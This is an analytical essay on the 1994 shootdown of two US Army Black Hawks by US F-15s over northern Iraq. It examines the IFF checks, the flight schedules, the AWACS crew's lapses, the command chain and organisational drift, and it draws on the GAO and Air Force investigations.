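# The 1994 Black Hawk Shootdown and Expectation-Driven Misidentification in Air Combat

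## The no-fly zone, the people in it and the ways to identify an aircraft

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The F-15 pilots mistook them for Hinds, Soviet-designed attack helicopters that the Iraqi military flew. All 26 people aboard the Black Hawks died: 15 Americans, five Kurds, three Turkish officers, two British officers and one French officer.

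The pilots failed at what armed forces call combat identification, which means deciding whether a detected aircraft is friendly, hostile or neutral, and of what type, before deciding whether to fire. *Who Goes There* (1993), a study the Office of Technology Assessment published for Congress ten months before the shootdown, reported that friendly fire caused 24 per cent of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War. It also observed that friendly fire is usually the last in a series of mistakes, and that poor planning, communication and discipline contribute at least as often as misidentification. The Black Hawk case fits that description. The pilots had several ways of checking what they had found, and other people had more. Whether one more cue from a machine would have saved the helicopters depends on what each of those checks could show and why it failed.

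### The operation and its aircraft

Operation Provide Comfort began in April 1991. After the Gulf War the Kurds of northern Iraq rebelled, the Iraqi army crushed the revolt, and more than half a million Kurds fled. The UN Security Council demanded an end to the repression, and the United States and twelve other countries sent forces to bring aid. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, describes how the coalition then barred Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel. Military documents call this no-fly zone the tactical area of responsibility. It contained a smaller security zone that no Iraqi forces could enter.

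By 1994 the main work was deterrence, and the crews had reasons to stay alert. Iraqi forces had fired on coalition aircraft in earlier years, gunmen had shot at coalition staff leaving the town of Zakhu in December 1993, and a journalist had been murdered in the north on 3 April. But the last Iraqi aircraft to cross the parallel, a jet, had done so fifteen months earlier, and no Iraqi helicopter had entered since the ban began, according to *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* by the Air Force lawyer Dawn Eflein. Coalition aircraft flew there daily. An unknown helicopter in the zone was therefore far more likely to belong to the coalition or its partners than to Iraq.

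The AWACS (Airborne Warning and Control System), a large radar aircraft, took off first each day and circled in Turkish airspace just north of the zone. Its crew had to control traffic to and from the zone, coordinate refuelling, warn of threats and identify unknown aircraft. One controller handled aircraft entering and leaving the zone, and another handled aircraft inside it. A senior director supervised both controllers and reported to a mission crew commander.

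The F-15s came next. Their pilots were to "sanitize" the zone, which meant searching it for hostile aircraft with radar and electronic equipment, and then circle as cover for the rest of the day's flights, which could include 30 to 40 fighters. Under the written rules, no other aircraft was supposed to enter before this sweep, so any aircraft the F-15s found during it would be there in violation of those rules.

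The Black Hawks did not follow this timetable. They served the Military Coordination Center at Zakhu, a few miles inside Iraq, which kept in contact with the Iraqi military, relief agencies and Kurdish leaders. The crews carried its staff and supplies, visited villages and flew search and rescue, and their plans changed with each day's needs. Leveson, Allen and Storey report in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that commanders had made an official exception to let the helicopters enter the zone before the sweep, because they went to Zakhu so often. On 14 April the two crews were taking officials much deeper into the zone than usual, towards the city of Irbil.

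### The chain of command and the rules for firing

Captain Eric Wickson led the pair of F-15s. His wingman, Lieutenant Colonel Randy May, outranked him and commanded their squadron, but in the air the lead pilot directed the flight. Both men talked by radio to the controllers aboard the AWACS. The AWACS also carried the Airborne Command Element, a major or lieutenant colonel who represented the air commander and had the authority to stop an engagement. This officer reported to a Mission Director at Incirlik Air Base in Turkey. The Mission Director answered to the air component's director of operations, who ran the daily flying for the air commander. An Air Force brigadier general and a Turkish counterpart commanded the whole task force.

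The Army helicopters were under a separate chain of command from the fighters. The air commander had tactical control of the helicopters, meaning he could direct their movements, but he did not assign their tasks as he did for the fighters. Leveson and colleagues point out that the two chains met only near the top, at the task force commander. There was therefore no natural place lower down for anyone to notice a misunderstanding between fighter pilots and helicopter crews.

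Two sets of orders governed an encounter with an unknown aircraft. One, the Airspace Control Order, was the rulebook for all aircrews and classed any intercept of an unidentified aircraft as an unusual event. Pilots had to report such events as soon as possible to the Airborne Command Element, or to the AWACS crew if that officer was unavailable. Officials of the operation told GAO that they designed the order to slow an engagement and give the command time to check.

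The other set was the rules of engagement, which set out when a pilot may fire and what checks must come first. Under the 1994 rules, crews were to identify unknown aircraft by any available means, four of which were listed: visual recognition, comparison with flight plans, electronic query and analysis of the aircraft's track. If other means failed, pilots were to intercept the aircraft and look at it, if feasible. Once they had identified an Iraqi military aircraft north of the parallel, they could destroy it. Eflein calls such rules status-based. No one had to see a hostile act or a sign of hostile intent, so the decision to fire depended entirely on identification.

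Accounts differ on whether the pilots also needed permission to engage. Eflein writes that they did not have to get clearance from the AWACS or warn the target, whereas Leveson and colleagues interpret the rules as leaving the decision to the Airborne Command Element. The passages of the Airspace Control Order that GAO quotes support a reading between these two. They required pilots to report and made any direction they then received final, but did not require them to wait for it. Other no-fly zones had tighter rules. Over Bosnia, pilots could fire on military aircraft only after repeated warnings, and over southern Iraq they needed AWACS clearance before engaging aeroplanes.

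### What each means of identification could prove

Most of the checks available to a pilot in 1994 could show that an aircraft was friendly, but very few could show that it was hostile. Failing to identify an aircraft as friendly was therefore much weaker evidence that it was hostile than it might seem.

The simplest way to identify an aircraft was to check the flight schedule. Planners issued a daily Air Tasking Order that listed flights, times and identification codes. If an aircraft appeared where and when the order listed a friendly flight, that was good evidence, though not proof, that it was friendly. If the order placed the flight elsewhere, a match was less likely but still possible, because crews run late and change routes. A missing entry showed only that the planners hadn't listed a flight, and it meant even less for helicopters, because the order gave their flying times only as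 "as required".

In IFF (identification friend or foe), the fighter's equipment transmits a radio query, a transponder in the other aircraft sends back a coded answer, and a valid answer appears on the pilot's display. GAO describes four kinds of query, called modes.

| Mode | What the answer contains | Use in the zone in 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| I | A general code, one of 32 | One code outside the zone, another inside it |
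| II | A code specific to one aircraft, one of 4,096 | With Mode IV, the primary means of identifying friends |
| III | An unprotected code that civilian aircraft also send | None |
| IV | An encrypted answer, for which both aircraft need compatible codes | With Mode II, the primary means of identifying friends |

A valid Mode IV answer was strong evidence of a friend, since an enemy would need the secret code to produce it. A valid Mode I answer was weaker evidence, because an enemy could copy its unencrypted code. No mode had an answer that meant "hostile". Pilots could call a result negative after either of two different events. In one, the other aircraft answered with an unexpected code, which showed that its transponder was working but on a different setting. A friendly crew's mistake would explain that very well. Whether the pilot saw such an answer depended on how he had set his own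 equipment. Some settings displayed any Mode I or II answer, whatever its code.

In the other case, no answer came back. Hostile aircraft don't answer, but friendly aircraft can also fail to answer for many reasons. Major General James Andrus, who presided over the Air Force's accident investigation, listed several in an opinion that GAO reprinted: a pilot selects the wrong query, equipment misprocesses the signal, someone loads a code incorrectly, two helicopters close together garble each other's answers, or a mountain blocks the line of sight. Another reason was that few allied aircraft carried the American system with its encrypted mode. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a chapter of the 1993 study for Congress, concludes that where the United States dominates the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly, so its failure to answer probably doesn't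 justify firing.

AWACS controllers could in principle identify an enemy aircraft by tracking it from takeoff at an Iraqi airfield. But the radar lost aircraft behind mountains, and when the echo returned, the operator could no longer tell where the aircraft had come from. Controllers answered pilots' questions in a short code. "Paints" meant a friendly IFF return at that position, and so a probable friend. "Hits" meant a radar contact of unknown identity. "Clean" meant that the controller saw nothing there, which was weak evidence that the area was empty, since mountains could hide aircraft from the radar.

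A direct radio call would have been the most natural check. A crew that answered in English with its call sign and position would have been very hard to mistake for Iraqis, and an answer that did not match a known flight would have justified suspicion and more questions. But silence meant little unless the pilot knew that the other crew could hear him. On 14 April the helicopter crews could not hear the fighters because they were on different frequencies, and the F-15s normally used anti-jamming radios that the Army helicopters lacked.

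The remaining method was the visual identification pass, in which a pilot flies past an unknown aircraft to look at it. This needs no cooperation from the other aircraft and can identify an enemy as well as a friend. Its weakness is that an aircraft's shape shows only its type, so the pilot has to see markings to know who owns it. Syria and Iran also had Hinds, as the lead pilot later acknowledged to GAO, so even a correct sighting of a Hind would not have proved that it was Iraqi. Clear American markings would have settled the matter, but failing to see any is evidence only if the observer was close and slow enough to have seen them. Some types also look alike from certain angles. The 1993 chapter cites a trade-journal description of the Soviet Su-27 fighter, which looks like an American F-14 from straight ahead.

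These checks could also fail together, because a ridge that blocked the fighter's IFF query to a low helicopter could also hide the helicopter from the AWACS radar. A pilot who treated the missing IFF reply and the missing radar contact as separate signs of an enemy would have overestimated the evidence, since the ridge caused both.

### The investigations and how far to trust them

The day after the shootdown, the Air Force convened an Aircraft Accident Investigation Board under Andrus. In 42 days, its members took testimony from 137 witnesses, tested the surviving IFF equipment and filmed an F-15 approaching a Black Hawk at various heights and distances. Every later account relies on their 25 volumes of evidence. Andrus attributed the shootdown to a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the task force and ended with the pilots' misidentification. He also wrote that the lead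 pilot had acted within the rules of engagement. Eflein doubts this because the rules required a positive identification, and the board found that the pilots were unlikely to see markings when their visual passes were so fast, high and distant.

The type of inquiry affected the legal risk witnesses faced when they testified. The Air Force normally also runs a safety investigation after a crash and promises witnesses confidentiality. An officer began one on the day of the shootdown, but it stopped when the Secretary of Defense ordered an accident investigation, which allows more public disclosure. Witnesses before the accident board spoke under oath, and prosecutors could use their testimony against them. The wingman was charged with negligent homicide and dereliction of duty, but the Air Force later dropped the charges. The lead pilot testified at the wingman's hearing under a grant of immunity.

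On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot said that his first encrypted query had brought a friendly answer. Nine days later he told the board that the answer had lasted only a second, and he attributed it to an equipment anomaly. The earlier version deserves more weight because he gave it before the inquiry had taken shape, but it can't be checked against a recording from his aircraft. According to Leveson and colleagues, he had forgotten to switch on his cockpit tape and had not made the required call for his wingman to do the same. The wingman did tape an account in his cockpit about 45 minutes after the shootdown, and later hearings received a transcript of a videotape from his aircraft. The AWACS also stored its radar and IFF returns on magnetic tape, which is better evidence than memory for the timing of electronic signals.

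GAO reviewed the board's work at the request of members of Congress, who asked it not to reinvestigate the shootdown itself. Its staff interviewed more than 160 people, including both pilots. They judged the board's investigation extensive and properly run, and corrected it on three points:

- The board's report left out the pilots' duty to report an unknown aircraft to the Airborne Command Element.
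- It repeated a former air commander's testimony that this officer had no decision-making authority, although better-placed witnesses had told the board the opposite.
- Andrus blamed the missing Mode I answer on the helicopters' use of the code for flights outside the zone. An Air Force task force later found that, on settings the pilots said they had used, the F-15s should have displayed any Mode I or II answer regardless of code.

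The third correction leaves the cause uncertain. It relies on the pilots' own description of their settings, so either that description was wrong or something else kept the answers off their displays. Among later writers, Eflein repeats the explanation that GAO rejected, and Leveson and colleagues apply GAO's correction to Mode IV, although neither the board nor GAO could find the cause of the Mode IV failure.

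The Defense Department refused to let GAO staff interview the officers who had decided on charges, so GAO could not rule out improper pressure on those decisions, though it found no evidence of any. The department accepted the review's main conclusions but maintained that the corrections would not have changed the board's view of the causes. GAO agreed that the account of the chain of events still held. But its head of special investigations, Bowron (1998), told a House subcommittee in *Operation Provide Comfort* that a fuller report might have raised further questions about the pilots and the Airborne Command Element, and that the answers could have been useful in the disciplinary proceedings.

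## What the pilots had been told and what their electronic checks returned

Wickson and May crossed into northern Iraq at 10:20 local time, about an hour after the two Black Hawks, and neither pilot knew that any Army helicopter was flying there. The evidence from the inquiries shows that people and documents did not mention the helicopters, and the pilots had some reason to take each omission as a sign that there were none. Leveson and colleagues make a stronger claim than this evidence supports, writing that almost everyone involved had repeatedly told the pilots there would be no friendly helicopters in the zone.

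### How the helicopters dropped off the schedule

The gap in coordination began in the planning. Until September 1991, a ground commander was responsible for coordinating helicopter flights with the rest of the air operation. Eflein found that nobody took over the task when his post ended. A colonel on the task force staff was responsible for matching helicopter flights with fighter cover, but he did not know this was part of his job.

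The Military Coordination Center sent the air planners a weekly helicopter schedule, but according to Leveson and colleagues, it was too incomplete to plan from. Daily situation reports updated the schedule, but they lacked full flight details and came too late for the next day's Air Tasking Order. There was also no procedure for passing them to the air planners. Nobody from the helicopter detachment had attended the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months. So the planners wrote "as required" for the Black Hawks, with no take-off time, route or destination.

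The pilots flew with a flow sheet on their knees, a summary of the order rather than the order itself. For every aeroplane, the sheet gave the call sign, the IFF codes and the exact times of take-off, entry into Iraq and refuelling. According to testimony that Eflein quotes, it held "everything that we needed to know to do the mission". In the order, "as required" meant that a Black Hawk might be in the zone at any hour. Whoever prepared the sheet left out the "as required" line because it gave a pilot nothing to plan around. Since the sheet timed every other flight to the minute, the omission suggested that no helicopter would be there at all.

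The leader of one F-16 squadron made a special effort to get the helicopter schedule, because F-16s sometimes flew low enough to meet the Black Hawks. The F-15s flew no missions that low, and their squadron's leader made no similar effort. The task force commander, Brigadier General Jeffrey Pilkington, was an active F-16 pilot and attended the F-16 squadron's briefings. According to Leveson and colleagues, he saw the helicopter schedule there and assumed that every squadron received it.

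The rule that fighters entered first made the omission more persuasive, because a pilot who believed the rule had no exceptions would expect an empty zone whatever his flow sheet listed. Leveson and colleagues describe an official exemption for the helicopters, whereas Eflein writes that neither the helicopter pilots nor the AWACS crew knew the rule covered helicopters, which had previously flown to Zakhu on days when no fighters flew. On either account, the Army crews thought they were free to enter, and nobody had told the F-15 pilots this.

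At 10:15, five minutes before crossing the border, Wickson radioed the Airborne Command Element to ask whether he had any information to pass on, and the officer said he had none. The standing orders required this call, and it came at a sensible time to learn of a late change. But the reply could mean either that the officer had checked and found no other traffic or that he had no news he thought relevant to the fighters. In the opinion that GAO reprinted, Andrus wrote that other crews normally learned the helicopters' routes and times only when the AWACS heard them by radio and relayed them, so a pilot who heard nothing about helicopters could not tell whether none were flying or the relay had failed.

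The belief that the zone was empty was therefore understandable, but it had less support than it seemed to. The flow sheet was copied from the order, so it could not independently confirm it. There was also evidence that fighters and Black Hawks did meet during the operation. In October 1993 the helicopter pilots had complained that fighters were locking their radars onto them too often, according to Leveson and colleagues, who cite a book by Joan Piper, whose daughter died in the shootdown. The schedule was easy to fix, and within a day of the deaths, commanders ordered planners to put helicopter flight times in the daily order.

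### The queries in order

At their last checkpoint before Iraq, the F-15 pilots changed their Mode I code from 42, which they had used over Turkey, to 52, the code for the zone. The Black Hawks stayed on 42. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they also routinely stayed on 42 in the zone and that no one had ever told them this was wrong.

At 10:22 Wickson's radar picked up a low, slow aircraft about 40 miles to the south-east. He locked on and sent a Mode I query. His display did not show the answer he would expect from a coalition aircraft using code 52. He gave the position to the AWACS, and the controller answered "clean there", meaning he saw nothing at that spot.

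Wickson then switched to Mode IV, the encrypted query. According to Leveson and colleagues, the display showed the symbol for a friendly aircraft for the first second and no valid answer for the remaining four or five seconds. He called the AWACS again with the contact's location, altitude and heading, and this time the controller reported "hits there", meaning a radar contact of unknown identity.

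Wickson tried both modes again as the fighters closed in, and May sent a single Mode IV query. Neither pilot got a response. The two then flew their visual passes. After calling the helicopters Hinds and arming a missile, Wickson sent a last query in Mode I, again got no response, and fired at 10:30.

The number of queries is uncertain. Andrus counted three Mode IV attempts by the lead pilot, one with a momentary answer and two without, whereas Leveson and colleagues specify only two in their reconstruction. According to GAO, Wickson described four interrogations to the board on 23 April, and the board included three of them in its report. Andrus explained that the board had reported only those it was certain of, because the pilot's testimony differed from his statement on the day of the shootdown. The accounts agree that an early Mode IV query brought a friendly answer and that the later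 queries did not.

### The friendly answer

Wickson said both in his statement on the day and in his later testimony that the friendly answer had appeared, though in the testimony he called it an "anomaly". Andrus also accepted that it had appeared. The weight Wickson gave the answer seemed to change between the two accounts.

The friendly reply should have been treated as strong evidence that the target was friendly, because an Iraqi Hind did not have the secret code needed to produce it. If the target was Iraqi, either the fighter's equipment had shown a friendly symbol in error or another coalition aircraft had sent the reply. A friendly aircraft could fail to reply for many reasons. One friendly reply followed by several missing ones therefore fit a friendly aircraft with an unreliable signal much better than it fit an enemy.

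The equipment tests offer little evidence of an anomaly. A few days after the shootdown, technicians working for the board found no fault that would have stopped Wickson's aircraft from sending queries and displaying answers in Modes I, II and IV. Pilots who had flown the same two F-15s immediately before and after the shootdown reported no problems. An anomaly remains possible, because a ground test cannot rule out a temporary fault in the air. But a pilot who doubts a positive response because his equipment may be faulty has just as much reason to doubt the lack of one, and the sensible course would have been to find out more before deciding.

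May's negative result is even weaker evidence than Wickson's. In the same tests, his aircraft could send a Mode IV query but could not display the Mode IV signals from the test set. Later laboratory examinations found no problem that would have affected performance, and May said he had successfully queried other aircraft. The test still leaves a real possibility that his display would have stayed blank whatever the helicopters sent.

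A genuine friendly answer would also narrow the possible reasons for the blanks, because it would mean that Wickson had selected the right kind of query at that moment and that at least one Black Hawk had the right code loaded. Andrus had listed wrongly loaded helicopter codes among his possible causes. The Army's commander in Europe objected that nothing in the board's report supported this, and the senior US commander in Europe agreed, but the sentence stayed in, with the objection attached to the report. An intermittent cause would better explain a signal that appeared for a second and then vanished. The helicopters were flying low over mountainous country, and Leveson and colleagues note that the fighters' radar returns from them faded at times. Two transponders answering close together could also have garbled each other's replies.

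None of this is an established finding. The missiles, crashes and fires destroyed one helicopter's transponder and part of the other's. Laboratory staff established that the surviving unit had been on, but not whether it had been fully working. The Virginian-Pilot, drawing on the investigators' chronology, reported that the AWACS had found at least two of the helicopters' IFF channels working earlier that morning. But Eflein found no evidence that the AWACS crew had checked Mode IV, which they were supposed to do for every aircraft entering Iraq. So nobody had an earlier Mode IV result to compare with what the F-15 pilots saw. After the shootdown, commanders required every aircraft to have verbal confirmation of a working Mode IV reply before it entered the zone.

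### The wrong code and the unused one

The failed Mode I check seemed to have a simpler explanation, which Andrus accepted, that the fighters were checking for code 52 while the helicopters were sending 42. In 1994 The Independent also wrote that the helicopters' IFF setting had compounded the other errors.

GAO rejected this explanation because of the settings Wickson had described in his testimony. The settings for one of the three interrogations in the board's report should have allowed any Mode I or Mode II answer to appear, whatever its code. The fourth interrogation, which the board had left out, used the same settings.

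The omitted interrogation is harder to explain. Wickson was closer to the helicopters than on his first attempt at those settings, and the AWACS was receiving Mode I and II replies from them at the time, so their transponders were evidently replying to interrogations. Unless Wickson misremembered his settings, the helicopter crews' use of the wrong code cannot explain why he saw no reply.

The code would still have mattered for any query that looked only for 52, because a Black Hawk sending 42 would have failed that check however often it was repeated. If Wickson's last query before firing was of this kind, it could not have helped him tell an Iraqi helicopter from an American one on its usual code, since both would have failed.

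A Mode II check might have worked better. The Airspace Control Order named Modes II and IV as the primary checks, but Wickson specified Modes I and IV in his preflight briefing. This replaced Mode II, a code specific to each aircraft, with Mode I, which all coalition aircraft in the zone were supposed to share. The Black Hawks were sending the wrong Mode I code, but the board found that their Mode II codes were correct throughout.

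Eflein writes that Mode II would not have helped because the Air Tasking Order listed no Mode II codes for the helicopters, so the fighter pilots had nothing to compare a response with. GAO's account conflicts with hers, citing the board's finding that the helicopters' codes matched those in the day's order. Even if GAO is right, the flow sheet omitted the helicopters altogether, so Wickson could not have used it to match a Mode II response to an Army flight.

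Yet even an unfamiliar code would have shown Wickson that the contact carried a working transponder and given him a number to read to the AWACS or the Airborne Command Element. Someone with the full order, or with a line to the helicopters' base, might then have traced it. By Wickson's own account of his settings, at least two of his queries should have returned a Mode II reply, even though he had not planned to use that mode. Its absence is as puzzling as that of the Mode I reply.

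### How no answer became evidence of an enemy

The pilots knew in principle that a failed IFF query did not prove an aircraft hostile. Wickson testified that before shooting he had to confirm both that the helicopters were "definitely not friendlies" and that they were "positively hostile", and that he needed to see them to confirm the second. May said the rules gave an unknown aircraft four ways to "come up friendly", including an electronic reply, confirmation from the AWACS and recognition by eye. On this understanding, a missing reply justified going closer to look, but not firing.

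But the missing replies also influenced what Wickson concluded when he looked. According to Eflein, Wickson identified the helicopters as Hinds from their location in the zone, the lack of an electronic response to repeated queries, their camouflage and their silhouettes. He knew the first two before he could see the helicopters. The failed queries were a proper reason to go down and identify the aircraft, but he also used them as evidence that the aircraft were Hinds.

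This rested on an argument by elimination. If every friendly aircraft in the zone is on the flow sheet and answers IFF, then a contact that is not on the sheet and does not answer cannot be friendly. The argument is valid, but both premises were false, because the sheet left out the helicopters and replies from friendly transponders are often not received. Removing either premise would have left the contact unidentified, and an unidentified helicopter in that zone could easily have been one of the Black Hawks that routinely flew there.

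The schedule and the electronic checks confirmed each other less than they seemed to, because some of their failures had a common cause. The operation had never properly included the helicopters in its planning, so their flights were missing from the schedule, the pilots had no Mode II codes to compare, and the Army crews were using the wrong Mode I code. To a pilot, an unscheduled aircraft that failed a Mode I check looked suspicious on two counts, though a friendly helicopter that the planners had overlooked was likely to fail on both. The Mode IV reply, which did not depend on the schedule or the Mode I code, had indicated a friend for about a second.

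## Why the AWACS crew and the command chain did not correct the error

The AWACS began receiving the helicopters' Mode I and II replies about seven minutes before the shootdown, according to GAO, though the replies never appeared on Wickson's display. The crew had also spoken to the helicopters at least twice that morning and had marked them as friendly on the screens. Yet nobody aboard told the F-15 pilots that friendly helicopters were in the zone.

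### The helicopters on the AWACS screens

The crew's displays had two markers for the helicopters. The crew had programmed the senior director's screen to show a letter H whenever the AWACS detected code 42, which the Black Hawks were still using. The H therefore depended on a live signal. The second marker was a track, a symbol that follows an aircraft across the screen. The en route controller, who handled aircraft entering and leaving the zone, had labelled it EE01 for the helicopters' call sign, Eagle Flight. If the signal stopped, the computer kept the track moving at its last known speed and direction.

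Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, which expands the analysis she published with Allen and Storey, reproduces the accident board's timeline. The table gives the last 20 minutes of the timeline in local time, alongside the radio exchanges.

| Time | On the AWACS screens | Between the AWACS and the F-15s |
|---|---|---|
| 10:11 | Returns fade in the mountains; the H disappears; EE01 keeps moving | |
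| 10:13 | An attention arrow appears on the senior director's screen | |
| 10:14 | The arrow disappears | |
| 10:15 | The crew adjusts the radar to detect slow aircraft | The Airborne Command Element has nothing to pass on |
| 10:20 | | The F-15s report entering the zone |
| 10:21 | The crew drops EE01 | |
| 10:22 | | First contact report; "clean there" |
| 10:23 | Intermittent IFF replies appear near the reported contact | |
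| 10:24 | The H reappears | |
| 10:25 | IFF replies become more frequent | Second contact report; "hits there" |
| 10:26 | IFF replies become continuous | |
| 10:27 | The en route controller marks the returns as unknown and tries to identify them | |
| 10:28 | The helicopters' returns become impossible to pick out | Wickson reports two Hinds; "Copy, Hinds" |
| 10:30 | | The F-15s fire |

The loss of signal at 10:11 was ambiguous because the returns had faded in the same way at 09:24, when the helicopters landed at Zakhu, and the crew thought of Army helicopters as flying to Zakhu and back. The air surveillance officer, who supervised the tracking of unidentified aircraft, noticed that the helicopter symbol no longer had a signal attached. She placed an arrow at the spot on the senior director's screen, and a light blinked on his console. He did not respond. After 60 seconds the system removed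 the arrow and the light, leaving no visible reminder of her unanswered question. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, the accident board never analysed the design of these displays.

At his court-martial, the senior director gave two reasons for dropping the helicopters' track, EE01. The crew had assumed that a helicopter with no signal was on the ground, and they did not want to mislead commanders in Turkey, who received a live picture from the AWACS screens. But only the track's position was wrong. Once the crew deleted the track, the picture no longer showed that friendly helicopters were somewhere in the zone. The Mission Director at Incirlik depended on that picture.

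A minute later Wickson reported his first contact, and the zone controller answered "clean there". On the board's timeline this was accurate, because the helicopters' signals did not return until 10:23. The reply Wickson heard at 10:25, "hits", is harder to defend. The right word was "paints", because IFF answers were arriving from the area he had reported, and the H had been back on the senior director's screen for about a minute.

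Sources differ on who gave that reply. Leveson and colleagues attribute it to the en route controller, as does the main narrative in *Engineering a Safer World*. The board's timeline and a later passage in the same book attribute it to the zone controller. He seems more likely because the F-15s had switched to his frequency. If he gave it, the pilots were getting their information from someone who had never spoken to the helicopters. If the en route controller did, he failed to connect the contact with the helicopters whose calls he had taken.

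The en route controller started to check at 10:27, but the fighters were closing fast. According to the board's report, the F-15 and Black Hawk returns were too close together on the screens for the last two minutes for the crew to identify the helicopters. The crew therefore lost its best evidence at about the moment Wickson called them Hinds. The zone controller replied "Copy, Hinds," which acknowledged the call without confirming it. He asked if the senior director was listening, and the senior director said yes but gave no instruction.

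### Two frequencies and no handover

The AWACS was the only link between the helicopters and the fighters, because the Black Hawks had stayed on the en route frequency while the F-15s were on the frequency for the zone. The separation was partly deliberate. Leveson and colleagues cite testimony by the task force commander, Pilkington, that he had been briefed on it as a safety measure, because the Black Hawks lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios.

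There was no corresponding rule for the fighters. The F-15s' radios could also transmit without anti-jamming, and the Airspace Control Order listed the aircraft types for which F-15 pilots had to use that mode, but the Black Hawk was not on the list. One of the two helicopters carried a compatible anti-jamming radio, but the air component had refused to supply the codes needed to synchronise it because some other Army helicopters lacked the equipment.

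A warning therefore had to pass from one AWACS controller to the other. The en route controller was supposed to hand each aircraft to the zone controller at the border. Crews had stopped doing this for helicopters because they usually flew only a few miles into Iraq and stayed briefly, so two handovers seemed a waste of effort. On 14 April the Black Hawks flew on towards Irbil still under the en route controller, and the zone controller did not know they were there.

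The en route controller did not know how far the helicopters were going. When the Army pilots left Zakhu, they reported flying from "Whiskey" to "Lima", the code names for Zakhu and Irbil. He did not recognise the names or look them up, and he thought the helicopters were still near the border. After the shootdown he searched for the card that explained the codes and found it in the surveillance section of the aircraft. At the senior director's trial, the defence could not find anyone at the AWACS crews' home base who had ever used the code names. The Army pilots believed they had given the AWACS their route, but the controller could not have passed it on in any useful form.

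### A new crew and disputed responsibilities

The crew members were on their first mission together. All but one of the controllers had served over northern Iraq before, but the team had trained in only one of the required two simulator sessions. The mission crew commander and the Airborne Command Element missed that session, and its list of friendly aircraft did not include Black Hawks. The zone controller had qualified two months earlier and was doing the job for the first time. His assignment was consistent with guidance suggesting that the least experienced controller should take the zone. A faulty console had forced the en route controller to move from his usual seat next to the zone controller to one behind the senior director.

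Two instructors were aboard to help the new crew with local practice. During the engagement one was taking a break in the galley and the other was asleep. They might not have helped anyway. Another controller testified that one of the instructors had told the crew about helicopters in the zone during a briefing, saying, "They're there, but don't pay any attention to them."

When the board asked who was responsible for tracking the helicopters, the mission crew commander said he did not know, and the senior director said that no one was. The surveillance officer testified that her section covered the area south of the 36th parallel and the controllers covered the zone. The controllers said that surveillance handled unknown aircraft everywhere, which is what Air Force regulations required. Each group could regard an unidentified contact in the zone as the other's job. These witnesses faced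 possible charges, so they had a motive to describe their duties narrowly. But experienced controllers and instructors who testified were also confused about helicopters, which suggests that the witnesses did not invent the problem for the trial.

Sources disagree even on whether written instructions existed. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), a detailed study of the shootdown, Snook reports finding no explicit procedures for controlling helicopters. Piper quotes an AWACS manual that required crews to record a helicopter's position every two minutes in Iraq because they could lose radar contact. The public parts of the board's report do not show whether crews kept such a log. If the rule existed and the crew had followed it, they would have had a recent position and direction for the Black Hawks when the signals faded.

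### The Airborne Command Element's authority and silence

A week before the shootdown, an Airborne Command Element had stopped an engagement by two F-15s. According to GAO, he overheard the pilots preparing to attack an Iraqi aircraft that he had determined was outside the no-fly zone, and he suspected a trap. They did not respond to several calls to stop, so he ordered them back to their patrol point or to base, and they returned to the patrol point. The director of operations commended him and told the F-15 detachment's representative that the Airborne Command Element's word was final. Some F-15 pilots were displeased, and several came to him that evening to ask whether he was a "combat player". The officer therefore had real authority, which his superiors had just supported, and he had been able to use it without waiting for the pilots to report.

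The Airborne Command Element on 14 April was a major who had flown 125 combat missions and had done this job for four months. He told the board that when he, too, overheard the F-15 pilots identify Hinds, he began working out a plan because he was considering the threat of an Iraqi trap. He did not intervene because he thought the pilots had not yet committed to an attack, and he expected them to ask for guidance, as their orders required. He later testified that he had misunderstood "engaged", the word Wickson used before firing, to mean that the fighters were going down to look.

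He also wrongly presumed that the Black Hawks had landed in the security zone, and he testified that he could not interpret the symbols on his radar screen. He feared a trap because he assumed that the helicopters were Iraqi, so the fear made him worry about tactics but did not lead him to question the identification.

GAO concluded that it was difficult to predict whether a direct call to him would have changed the outcome. The call would at least have gained time. He testified that he and the AWACS crew normally tried to find out who an unknown aircraft belonged to before he asked the fighters to identify it visually. The en route controller, who had spoken to the Black Hawks less than 40 minutes earlier, was on the same AWACS.

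### Why several checkers gave so little protection

In theory, many people could have caught the pilots' mistake. In a hypothetical case, five people each have an even chance of noticing a friendly helicopter and speaking up. If their failures are independent, all five will miss it only once in 32 times. But if all five rely on the same symbol, and it is missing half the time, they will all miss the helicopter half the time, and adding a sixth person who relies on that symbol would not help.

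The AWACS crew and its commanders were closer to this second situation. Most of them believed that helicopters stayed near Zakhu, and their screens drew on the same signals and symbols. They also relied on one another to speak up. A colleague's silence is evidence that an aircraft is hostile only if he would probably have spoken up had it been friendly. To do that, he must know about the friendly aircraft, think it is his job to mention it and believe there is still time. Nobody on the AWACS clearly met all three conditions.

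Silence also misled both the F-15 pilots and the Airborne Command Element. The board's senior legal adviser told GAO that the pilots had reason to believe the Airborne Command Element was following their conversation, so they could take his silence as consent. The Airborne Command Element took their failure to ask for guidance as a sign that they had not decided to attack. Neither side had given the other any new information about the helicopters.

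The visual identification made an objection even less likely. AWACS crew members testified at the court-martial that responsibility passed to the pilots once they had visually identified the helicopters as hostile. A controller can reasonably give weight to a pilot who can see the aircraft, but the crew's silence may have influenced Wickson's identification. He had asked the AWACS for information before he looked, and because the crew did not mention friendly aircraft, he still expected the zone to be empty.

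### Practical drift and the control model

Snook, an Army lieutenant colonel with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, analyses the pilots, the AWACS crew and the wider organisation separately, then connects them through "practical drift", his term for the slow separation of everyday practice from written procedure. Controllers skipped the handover, for example, because it seemed pointless for short flights to Zakhu. Nothing went wrong, so the shortcut became normal, while people elsewhere could still assume that the written procedure was being followed. The danger appeared only when a helicopter flew deep into the zone and the fighters needed the zone controller to know about it.

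Drift also helps explain why the helicopters kept using the wrong Mode I code for months, although AWACS crews had noticed it. The operation had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident, so its members had little reason to think their shortcuts were dangerous. But drift is a gradual departure from existing rules. If Snook is right that there were no written procedures for controlling helicopters, part of the problem was that the rules had never been written. Drift also does not explain why the senior director ignored an arrow on his screen that morning.

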